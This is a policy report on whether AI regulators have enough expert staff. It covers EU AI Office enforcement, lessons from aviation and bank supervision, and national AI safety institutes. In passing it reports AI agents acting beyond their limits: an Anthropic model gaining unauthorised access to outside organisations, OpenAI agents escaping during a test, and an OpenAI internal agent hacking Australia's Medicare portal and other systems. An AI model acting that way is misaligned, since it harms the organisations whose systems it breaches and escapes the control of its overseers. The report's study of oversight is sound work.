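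Even with these substitutes, the Office still needs a core of in-house experts who can tell when outside advice is wrong. A team of perhaps 20 good evaluators could direct contractors, question the panel and read developers' reports critically.

### Enforcement so far

In March 2026, before the EU AI Office could compel companies to cooperate, an official said that larger providers had hesitated to share information, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

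The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

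In October, Euronews reported that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient. This suggests that someone at the Office had enough expertise to see what was missing.

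All the enforcement reported so far uses the power to request information. The Office has not publicly fined a company or ordered one to change a model under these rules. That is not unusual after four months. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

The clearest public evidence that staffing has held back enforcement is a September article in The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 20 people. It found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Before the Office's enforcement powers began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, argued that it had so few people that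 it should concentrate on the most capable models.

Virkkunen gave a different reason for leaving some companies out of the first requests, saying that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). That may be true, but an office with more staff might have asked every company anyway, to get the answers in writing.

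Staffing is only part of the explanation. The New York Times also blamed European fears about competitiveness, and Donald Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine for Google under another law. In the Hugging Face case, the Office has a legal problem as well, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI agents escaped during a test. More evaluators could explain how the agents escaped, but they could not settle that dispute.

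The Office could probably do some compulsory testing with the people it has. On the earlier assumptions, ten full-time testers could cover about twelve releases a year. Ten people is about a quarter of the safety unit, so this would work only if that many have the right skills and can leave their other work. A shortage of people does not by itself rule out a first evaluation, though the Office may have good reasons for starting with documents.

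### Whether legal power can replace expertise

In the reply to Parliament, Virkkunen answered the Commission's critics partly by pointing to the Office's technical staff and ENISA's help. The Commission also relies heavily on its legal powers. Virkkunen told Parliament that from August companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to models. In September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

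The Commission can reasonably argue that a regulator does not need to know how to build a frontier model, or even test one, if it can make the developer explain how it did both. The engineers who designed a failed safeguard understand it best, and the Office can question them. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer. UK AISI has more testers but no power to compel answers.

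Enforcement with few specialists works best when officials can check one answer against another. The AI Office can ask 30 companies how they watch for misbehaving agents and notice if 29 answer and one avoids the question. It can also compare a company's report with an interview. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who can point officials to the right document. Officials doing this work must be able to follow a technical explanation and spot a gap, but they don't need to be able to produce the explanation themselves. There are many more such people than frontier engineers, and they are cheaper to hire.

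Relying on documents, interviews and whistleblowers works much less well if everyone at the company is mistaken. Suppose a developer's testers give its model too few tokens to show what it can do, and the developer honestly reports that the model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. Its documents would be complete, its engineers would say the same thing in interviews, and a whistleblower would have nothing to report. The AI Office could discover the mistake only by getting the model and running a better test. The threat of a fine wouldn't deter the developer either, since it would believe that it had complied.

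The AI Office's power to demand access to a model also does not guarantee that it will get it. A binding American order against sharing the model would probably stop a developer from complying, as it would with a British law. The Office has not yet publicly forced a developer to hand over a model.

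## What expertise gaps did at aviation and financial regulators

The EU AI Office has to judge frontier models largely from what developers tell it. Aviation and banking regulators have similarly relied on companies for decades, because an aircraft maker or a bank usually understands its own products better than officials do. When this arrangement failed, investigators could read internal documents and question staff, so the evidence about skills gaps is better in these industries than in AI.

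### How aircraft makers check their own work

Before an airline can fly a new American airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design. It does not have enough engineers to check every part, so it uses delegation, which means transferring checking work to the regulated firm or to another body. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how this works at Boeing:

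1. Boeing sets up a unit of its own employees, and the FAA authorises the unit to act on its behalf.
2. Boeing's designers produce a new part, such as a wing flap, with evidence that it meets the safety rules.
3. A member of the unit checks the evidence and decides, for the FAA, whether the flap complies.
4. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues a certificate if the aircraft meets its standards.

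The FAA is supposed to delegate reviews of low-risk and familiar designs, and to have its own engineers review new or safety-critical ones. Members of the Boeing unit that does the delegated reviews represent the FAA, but Boeing pays and manages them.

Delegation has advantages. The person who best understands a piece of flight software probably works for the company that wrote it. Most aviation regulators worldwide delegate some work, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so for years the system looked very successful.

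The FAA had few people overseeing Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, counted 45 staff in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, including 24 engineers, against about 1,500 people in the company's unit. That is one FAA employee for every 33 people in the unit, and one FAA engineer for every 62. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites a slightly lower count by the Transportation Department's inspector general, of 42 staff, including 23 engineers.

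Overseers are meant to check only part of the work, so a low ratio does not prove that the office was too small. It is more worrying that the office had just two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new engineers. They had to approve the work that the FAA had kept as well as supervise the work it had delegated.

### How the 737 MAX was certified

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, and in some conditions the nose tended to rise too far. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down on an aircraft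 that was flying normally.

Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012. Because the MAX was a modified 737, the rules required checks only on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensor was the same as before, so it fell outside the checks, even though a fault in it could now do much more harm.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight tests it extended the system to low speeds, where MCAS was much more aggressive, but did not update its safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the last two revisions of the software, including the one the FAA certified. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft each time MCAS activated by mistake, and so concluded that several false activations were no worse than one.

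The FAA delegated a growing share of certification tasks to Boeing during these years, from 28 of 87 (32%) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too. The FAA board responsible for training requirements did not fully understand MCAS either, because the system had been removed from the draft pilots' manual.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and all 189 people on board died. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157.

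### Whether better experts would have caught the flaw

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. An engineer who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor, could act repeatedly and worked at low speed would have had an obvious reason to ask what would happen if the sensor failed. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

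The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people behave when they use machines. Such a specialist might have doubted that pilots surrounded by alarms would react as quickly as Boeing assumed. A larger office with the same mix of engineers could still have missed this problem.

Other causes had little to do with the FAA's skills. Boeing described MCAS in pieces across several documents, and important safety information reached the FAA too late for it to influence the design. Members of Boeing's unit had to try to settle problems inside the company before taking them to the FAA. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of its authorised representatives said they had felt "undue pressure". The House Committee, whose report was written by Democratic staff, also found cases in which senior FAA managers overruled their own experts in ways that suited Boeing, which having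 more experts would not have prevented.

Delegation probably caused part of the skills gap. The review team suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge Boeing's work because they were so little involved in it. Engineers who spend years reading summaries of other people's tests get less practice at testing. An AI regulator that starts by reviewing developers' reports, as the EU's does, could therefore find it harder to run its own tests later, even if none of its staff leave.

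### Countries that relied on the American certificate

It would be wasteful for every country to spend almost five years certifying the same airliner. Under mutual recognition agreements, the country where the manufacturer is based does the full certification, and other countries accept most of the result. Before giving their own approval, those countries can "validate" the certificate by reviewing features that are new or especially important. The EU and Canada each have such an agreement with the United States.

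The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada had reviewed the MAX themselves before the crashes. EASA had recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, but Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document. The analysis might not have revealed the flaw, because Boeing had not updated it after adding MCAS, but an experienced European engineer who noticed the omission could still have asked about it.

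After the second crash, European and Canadian regulators stopped accepting the FAA's assessments without checking them. China and the EU grounded the MAX before the United States did. EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself, and it reviewed parts of the flight controls other than MCAS. Canadian and European pilots flew their own tests in August and September 2020. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, but Canada and Europe waited until January 2021. Both then allowed pilots to switch off a distracting stall warning when it sounded by mistake, a procedure the FAA had not adopted.

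EASA could do this because it employs people who regularly certify Airbus aircraft. Canada also has a long history of building aircraft. Indonesia and Ethiopia, where the two flights crashed, had no comparable industry and much less capacity to question an American certificate. Only eight of the 157 people killed on the Ethiopian flight were US citizens, and most of the victims came from countries whose governments had relied on the FAA.

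A middle power that accepts American tests of AI models but keeps its own testing team would be in roughly Europe's position. It could save effort on ordinary releases, look closely at anything new, and take over the testing if it lost confidence in the Americans. If it accepted the tests instead of hiring a team, it would be in Ethiopia's position. It would need to have the team in place before a crisis. EASA could hardly have recruited and trained a certification department in the 20 months the aircraft was grounded.

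Even good foreign experts need access to what they are reviewing. The FAA invited the nine foreign regulators to join the 2019 review, but American export controls limited what the team could see. In June 2026, the US used the same kind of law to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

The crashes also damaged trust in the FAA more generally. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the review a blow to the agency's long-established primacy among the world's aviation regulators. The FAA earned that position over decades. American AI testers have had only a few years to build a similar reputation, and other governments have less reason to defer to them.

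### American delegation since the crashes

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates certain safety decisions. It also gives the FAA more control over who joins a manufacturer's unit. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the act allows larger penalties for pressuring the unit's employees. Earlier penalties were small for a company of Boeing's size, including a $1.21 million settlement of two cases involving such pressure.

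The new law could not immediately produce experienced engineers. Two months later, Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the inspector general had found the FAA still struggling with limited engineering resources. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the modified-aircraft rule that had allowed the MAX's sensor to be overlooked.

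The act also led the FAA to appoint an outside panel, which studied Boeing's safety culture for about a year. In a summary published by the FAA, the panel described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff. Some members of the delegated unit doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel issued its report in February 2024, seven weeks after a fuselage panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Poor production work caused that accident rather than a flaw in the approved design, so better certification of MCAS would not have prevented it.

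The FAA has since tested delegation by comparing Boeing's findings with those of its own staff. Boeing had lost the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue them for some aircraft of both types in alternate weeks, while FAA staff issued them in the other weeks. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing and FAA staff produced comparable quality findings over eight months, so the agency returned the authority to Boeing for all aircraft of both types on 20 July 2026.

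The comparison is good evidence about issuing airworthiness certificates, although Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. Deciding whether new flight software is safe in the first place takes much more judgement. An AI institute could still use the method by testing a sample of models itself and comparing its results with the developers'.

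American policy still favors both delegation and closer oversight. A bill before Congress would require the FAA to issue guidance on delegating certification work for electric air taxis, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In November, Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that the inspector general had opened another audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and suppliers.

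### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulators delegate a calculation rather than an inspection. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets the capital standards. Its 1988 rules gave each type of loan a fixed risk weight and required capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank with €100 million of them needed €8 million in capital.

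The earlier rules treated a loan to a strong company and a loan to a weak one as equally risky. The rules published in 2004, known as Basel II, therefore let banks use their own risk models with their supervisor's approval. Under this approach, a bank estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. A common formula turns these estimates into a risk weight.

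Small changes in a bank's estimate of default risk can substantially change how much capital it must hold. Suppose a bank lends €100 million in equal amounts to 200 companies for two and a half years, and would lose 45% of any loan that defaulted. If it estimates a 1% annual chance of default, the Basel II formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. If it estimates 0.5%, the requirement falls by a quarter, to about €5.6 million. The two estimates differ by one expected default a year, so a supervisor would need many years of data, or a very good understanding of the model, to tell which was right.

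Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied what German banks did with this freedom in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). The banks moved to the new system in stages, so a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules at the same time. This let the researchers compare loans within one bank and reduced the risk of merely comparing careful banks with careless ones. Their records of individual loans showed both the banks' estimates and which borrowers later defaulted.

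The banks systematically underestimated the risk of loans covered by their models. A 2016 version of the paper put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks could hold less capital against these loans than against loans under the standard rules, even though the loans under the models defaulted more often. Banks that had more to gain from low estimates underestimated risk more.

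The banks charged higher interest on the loans made under their models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told their supervisors. Honest forecasting error could explain some of the low estimates, since few banks expected the 2008 financial crisis. The supervisors had approved the models and had the power to reject them, but could not easily see that the estimates were too low.

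### A limit that does not depend on the model

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed an "output floor" that limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. When the rule is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the amount calculated under the standard rules. The EU began to phase it in during 2025.

Take a bank with €1,000 million of company loans that all have a standard risk weight of 100%, and a model that halves it:

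| | Standard rules | Bank's model | Model with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | €1,000 million | €500 million | €725 million |
| Minimum capital at 8% | €80 million | €40 million | €58 million |

The floor adds €18 million to the capital the bank would otherwise need. It also removes the reward for making the model more optimistic. A bank that got its figure down from €500 million to €400 million would save another €8 million of capital without the floor, but nothing with it. The supervisor can enforce this without understanding the model, because it needs only the standard calculation.

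However, the floor makes the rules less accurate for some honest banks. If a bank's loans really are safe enough to justify €500 million in capital, the floor makes it hold more than their risk requires. The bank might then make riskier loans, because its capital requirement would not rise until its own estimate exceeded the floor. A bank above the floor can also still gain by lowering its estimates.

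Something similar could help AI regulators with few specialists. They could require basic safeguards for any model above a certain size or general ability, even if the developer's tests found nothing dangerous. The EU AI Act already does this in part by presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, although the developer can contest this. The rule is crude, but officials can apply it without repeating the developer's evaluations.

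### Examiners who did not use the powers they had

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could demand Bernard Madoff's records, question him and check his trades with other institutions. It still failed to discover that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money. By the time he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

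The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its teams were relatively inexperienced. One focused on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers, because that was the kind of misconduct its members knew how to investigate. They did not seriously test whether he was trading at all.

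The examiners needed only to ask an outside body whether Madoff had made the trades he claimed. One team drafted a letter requesting independent trading data but did not send it because it thought the data would take too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the central clearing house, where most American share trades are settled. He later told Kotz that he expected them to call and discover the fraud, but they did not check his trades with the clearing house.

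Kotz found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff had influenced the staff, so a lack of skill explains the case better than corruption does. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had sent the SEC detailed reasons to suspect fraud. The staff needed enough understanding to recognise that these were serious, and the habit of checking a claim with somebody other than the person who made it. Neither required advanced mathematics, and an AI regulator can teach the habit to people who have never built a model.

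The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, had powers over Northern Rock, a bank that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets to fund its mortgages. When those markets froze in August 2007, Northern Rock could not replace this funding. Customers began queuing to withdraw their savings in September, and the government nationalised the bank the following February.

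The FSA's internal auditors found in *The Supervision of Northern Rock* (2008) that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about its weak funding. The FSA had assigned too few people to supervise the bank, and its managers had not properly checked their work. Three different heads of department had been responsible for Northern Rock in less than three years. The FSA also had not set the bank a programme for reducing its risks, and had extended the period before its next full assessment to three years.

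High turnover can therefore do damage even when no posts are vacant. A new supervisor can read a bank's file but may not know which of the bank's answers sounded evasive the previous year. UK AISI faces a similar danger when the person who knows a developer's history of safeguards leaves.

Northern Rock also shows that technical approval can be falsely reassuring. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's use of its own risk models, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Run on the Rock* (2008). The bank expected to need less capital as a result and raised its dividend by about 30%. Its models estimated losses from mortgages, but the immediate danger was that lenders would stop funding it. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by testing a model carefully for biological risk when the most serious danger was theft of the model.

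### Whether more supervisors would have helped

*The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, argues against hiring more people, the obvious response to these failures. It points out that Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 by 2011, but that this increase had not prevented the worst financial crisis in decades.

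Haldane and Madouros blamed the complexity of the rules. The first Basel rules were 30 pages long, the second 347 and the third 616. A large bank might have to make more than 200 million calculations to work out its capital. They argued that each extra rule gives firms more places to hide risk and supervisors more boxes to check, so hiring more supervisors helps little. They preferred a shorter rulebook, enforced by fewer but more experienced people.

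In a comparison of about 100 large banks, a simple leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets, predicted which banks would fail better than the complex risk-weighted measure did. The simple ratio also has the advantage that a competent accountant can check it.

The main reply is that firms can exploit simple rules too. If every loan needs the same capital, a bank can earn more by replacing safe loans with risky ones without changing its leverage ratio. The ratio may also have predicted failures well partly because most banks were not yet trying to satisfy it. The Basel Committee accepted in a 2013 discussion paper that its rules had become very complex, but still wanted them to reflect differences in risk. It ended up using both approaches, with a leverage ratio and the output floor limiting what banks could do with their models.

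The staffing figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure the number of regulators and not their skill, and because regulators took on many new duties after 1980. The figures also do not show what would have happened with fewer people. A few more experienced engineers would very probably have helped at the FAA's Boeing office, where two technical staff covered each aircraft programme.

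The argument supports choosing AI rules that suit the available staff. Officials can easily check compliance with a rule that developers must give outside testers two weeks with the final version of a model. A requirement that developers reduce every systemic risk to an "acceptable" level is much harder to check, because specialists have to decide what counts as acceptable. A regulator with ten good evaluators may be better off with clear minimum requirements and a few deep investigations than with hundreds of pages of developers' analysis.

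### How AI differs from aircraft and banks

AI regulators have to work without several things that make oversight easier in the older industries:

| | Airliners | Bank lending | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed standards** | Detailed rules for each system | Common formulas and definitions of default | Few agreed tests or pass marks |
| **Approval** | Required before passengers fly | Required before a bank uses its own model for capital | Not generally required before release |
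| **Time for checking** | Almost five years for the 737 MAX | Years of loan records | Often days or weeks |
| **Evidence of failure** | Crashes, with flight recorders and public investigations | Defaults and losses | Incidents that may be hidden or hard to interpret |

The lack of agreed standards for AI has the largest effect on staffing. An FAA engineer can compare a design with a written rule, and a new recruit can learn the rules from colleagues. An AI evaluator often has to decide what to test and which results would be worrying before judging the model, which takes more experienced staff. Agreed standards don't guarantee safety, however. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX, and the aircraft was still unsafe.

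Mandatory approval gives a regulator time. If the FAA has too few engineers, it can in principle make Boeing wait, although the company and its customers will complain. UK AISI cannot delay a release, so if it has too few testers, it either finishes late or tests less. The EU can withdraw a model after release, but its rules do not require developers to get a certificate before release.

Shorter product cycles make mistakes harder to correct. Five years was long enough for someone at the FAA to notice that MCAS had changed, though nobody did. An AI developer can replace a model before an investigation of the previous one is finished. However, evaluators can run the same model thousands of times at modest cost, so a small AI team can collect some kinds of evidence much faster than an aviation regulator, which can't crash thousands of aircraft to see how they fail.

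Aviation and financial regulators had clear data on accidents and defaults, which may be the hardest advantage for AI regulators to reproduce. Two similar crashes within five months persuaded regulators around the world that the MAX had a serious problem. Loan defaults let Behn and his colleagues compare banks' predictions with what happened. If an AI model helps a criminal write a computer virus, investigators may never learn that it was involved. A developer can also underestimate a rare danger for years without any public event proving it wrong.

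Researchers could partly fill this gap by copying the German study. They could record the scores developers report for dangerous abilities, then have independent testers run the same tests with better tools and larger budgets. If developers' estimates were low mainly where a higher score would have forced them to add expensive safeguards, that would suggest manipulation. Poor elicitation would be a more likely explanation if the errors were similar everywhere. The testers would need access to the same model versions the developers tested, and the study would need to cover enough models to distinguish a pattern from chance.

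### Public and private auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems to draw lessons for AI from other high-risk industries. They concluded that the best division of work between public and private bodies depends on how serious the danger is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to check a company's claims. On all three, they found good reasons for governments to do some of the auditing of advanced AI themselves.

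They would leave some of the work to private auditors, who could check a company's security and management, since firms in other industries already sell similar services. Auditors could also run "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. But government staff should take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially "grey-box" and "white-box" tests, which give the tester partial or full information about a model's inner workings. Brundage and colleagues would leave more of this work to private auditors.

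This division makes sense after the MAX. If the FAA had let Boeing's unit approve seats and galleys but kept the review of a new system that could override the pilots, its engineers would have had more time to examine that system. The division also leaves the government with the jobs that require the scarcest people. A private market could greatly reduce the number of staff a government needs while barely changing how hard it is to recruit the staff it still needs.

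Private auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the company they audit is often their customer. This conflict is worse in an industry with few companies. An accounting firm that loses one bank as a client has many others, but an AI auditor that offends one large developer could lose a sixth of its market. Stein and colleagues recommend that public capacity grow with the industry's risk, size and market concentration.

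They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU could need hundreds of public employees to audit AI, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. The comparison is rough, because nuclear inspectors have many sites to visit, whereas a handful of companies develop most frontier models. But AI models change much faster than reactors. The AI Office's safety and compliance units had 72 people in total in July 2026, many of whom had other duties. UK AISI has about 200 staff, which is closer to the suggested scale for technical work, but it has no auditing powers and serves a much smaller jurisdiction.

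## Sharing experts and test results between countries

Few middle powers will ever employ hundreds of AI auditors. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.8 million for its first four years, enough to fund UK AISI for about three months. A government with a budget this small can borrow experts from other countries, rely on their tests or use private evaluators, but it still has to decide which specialists it needs at home.

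### Seven institutes and their American counterpart

| Institute | Host | Technical staff | Budget | Power over developers | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Unknown (14) | A$29.8m over four years | None | Joint tests, with its own run in Mandarin |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Unknown (9) | C$50m over five years | None known | Joint tests |
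| France | Several existing agencies | Unknown (6) | Unknown | None known | Joint tests, with its own variations |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Unknown | Unknown | None known | None known |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unknown (3) | Unknown | None known | Joint tests, with its own run in Japanese |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Unknown (12) | About A$11m a year (unofficial) | None known | Led joint tests, regional red-teaming, agent test with South Korea |
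| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unknown (7) | Unknown | None known | Joint tests, agent test with Singapore |
| US CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Unknown | About US$10m in 2026 (press report) | None | Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's |

Technical headcount is the biggest unknown. The numbers in brackets show how many people from each country contributed to a joint test of AI agents in 2025. They are only a rough guide to an institute's headcount, because some of these people work for other organisations and some institute staff may not have taken part. The nine participants, including the UK, the EU and Kenya, supplied 70 people in total, fewer than UK AISI has on its technical staff.

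The Australian figures come from *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial papers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Singaporean budget figure is second-hand, from Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026).

### Where the staff come from

Australia chose to set up its institute as a new central team inside a government department, as Britain did. The staff have one job and answer to one minister, so the government can move them all onto an urgent problem. But it has to recruit nearly all of them. Ministers announced the institute in November 2025 and expected it to be able to test frontier models by the end of April 2026.

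Japan put its institute in an existing public IT agency and borrowed staff from other ministries and research bodies. Borrowed staff can start quickly and know the industries their home agencies deal with. However, their agencies may want them back, and borrowing can't supply skills that those agencies lack. Before Australia had an institute, it also borrowed researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, for a joint test of models in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

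Singapore gave the job to a university centre that already worked on digital trust. A university can hire foreigners and pay researchers without following civil service rules, and draw on a steady supply of students. But it is less suited to tests that use secret intelligence, and academics may prefer publishable research to repeating the same tests on every new model. Even so, Singapore has done more of the network's practical work than most larger countries.

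India plans to spread projects across universities and research centres. France coordinates existing public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and its national measurement laboratory. Such a network costs little to set up and can draw on specialists across the country, but it responds slowly because its members all have other work when a developer offers a model for a week. South Korea and Canada fall between these designs. South Korea attached its institute to a large state laboratory, while Canada combines a small government office with outside researchers.

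A central team is probably the best choice for a government that expects early access to models. If a government doesn't expect early access, a university or a network can do most of the useful work on public models at lower cost.

### Australia's new institute

Only one of the Australian institute's four teams does technical evaluation. The others track risks, advise agencies and deal with regulators. The February 2026 ministerial paper describes the institute as having no statutory powers or enforcement role.

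Its budget was controversial from the start. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that it had A$3.5 million for its first financial year, compared with A$120 million a year for the British institute. The minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the capability would grow. The Australian budget averages about A$7.5 million a year over four years. That would cover 32 to 39 people at UK AISI's mid-scale pay and pension costs if the institute bought no computers. With a quarter of the money, the evaluation team could employ eight to ten people, which is close to the simplest case in the earlier staffing calculation.

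The institute has recruited some good people. Its head, Kate Conroy, is a philosopher who led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the team included people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind. He said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In May the institute signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share methods, expertise and intelligence about risks.

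These hires show that a small institute can attract people with frontier experience. At least one of them had worked for the British institute, so the hiring also moved expertise from one middle power to another. The agreements reduce the harm from this kind of move if former colleagues can keep working together.

### The Medicare breach

According to the Australian government, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the disclosure on 24 September 2026, three months after the breach.

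Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that the government gave to Parliament:

1. On 19 June, OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from a health statistics agency, then hacked the Medicare portal run by Services Australia.
2. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
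3. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later.
4. On 15 September, Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
5. Nine days after the email arrived, the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of it.

The process took about 92 days. OpenAI accounted for 83 of them, taking up to 54 days to record the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Better staff at Services Australia or the institute could have shortened only the last nine days, unless someone had detected the intrusion independently.

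The institute's evaluators could not have prevented the breach by testing OpenAI's public models, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. The institute was only a few weeks old and had no power to demand access to the agent. The British experience with internal models suggests that a much larger team would have had the same problem.

Ordinary security staff had a better chance of catching the problem. According to OpenAI's email, the portal's public interface let an outsider send instructions to the server without a password. A penetration tester, who attacks systems with permission to find such flaws, might have found this one before June. Someone watching the server's traffic might also have noticed the intrusion on the day it happened.

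An official audit had already found Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The audit did not examine this flaw, so it doesn't prove that the agency should have caught it. But it supports the government's 2026 advice to its agencies. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the government told them that they did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves and should first fix the security problems they had neglected.

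AI specialists would have been most useful once the email arrived, when they could have asked OpenAI for a complete record of the agent's actions, the instructions it received and any other Australian systems it had tried. The agent had reached three more, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Security staff could check that against the server's logs, but understanding why the agent moved from one target to the next takes someone who has read many agent transcripts.

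The simplest improvement would have been an agreed contact. Australia's AI Safety Institute works with frontier labs under memorandums of understanding, according to its *About us* page. If such an agreement had specified whom developers should call after an incident, OpenAI would have had no reason to use a public inbox. This requires only one person on duty.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One is to consider requiring developers to report safety incidents within a set time. The government also plans a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. These plans are not yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no reporting duty, and the government intends to introduce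 legislation in 2027.

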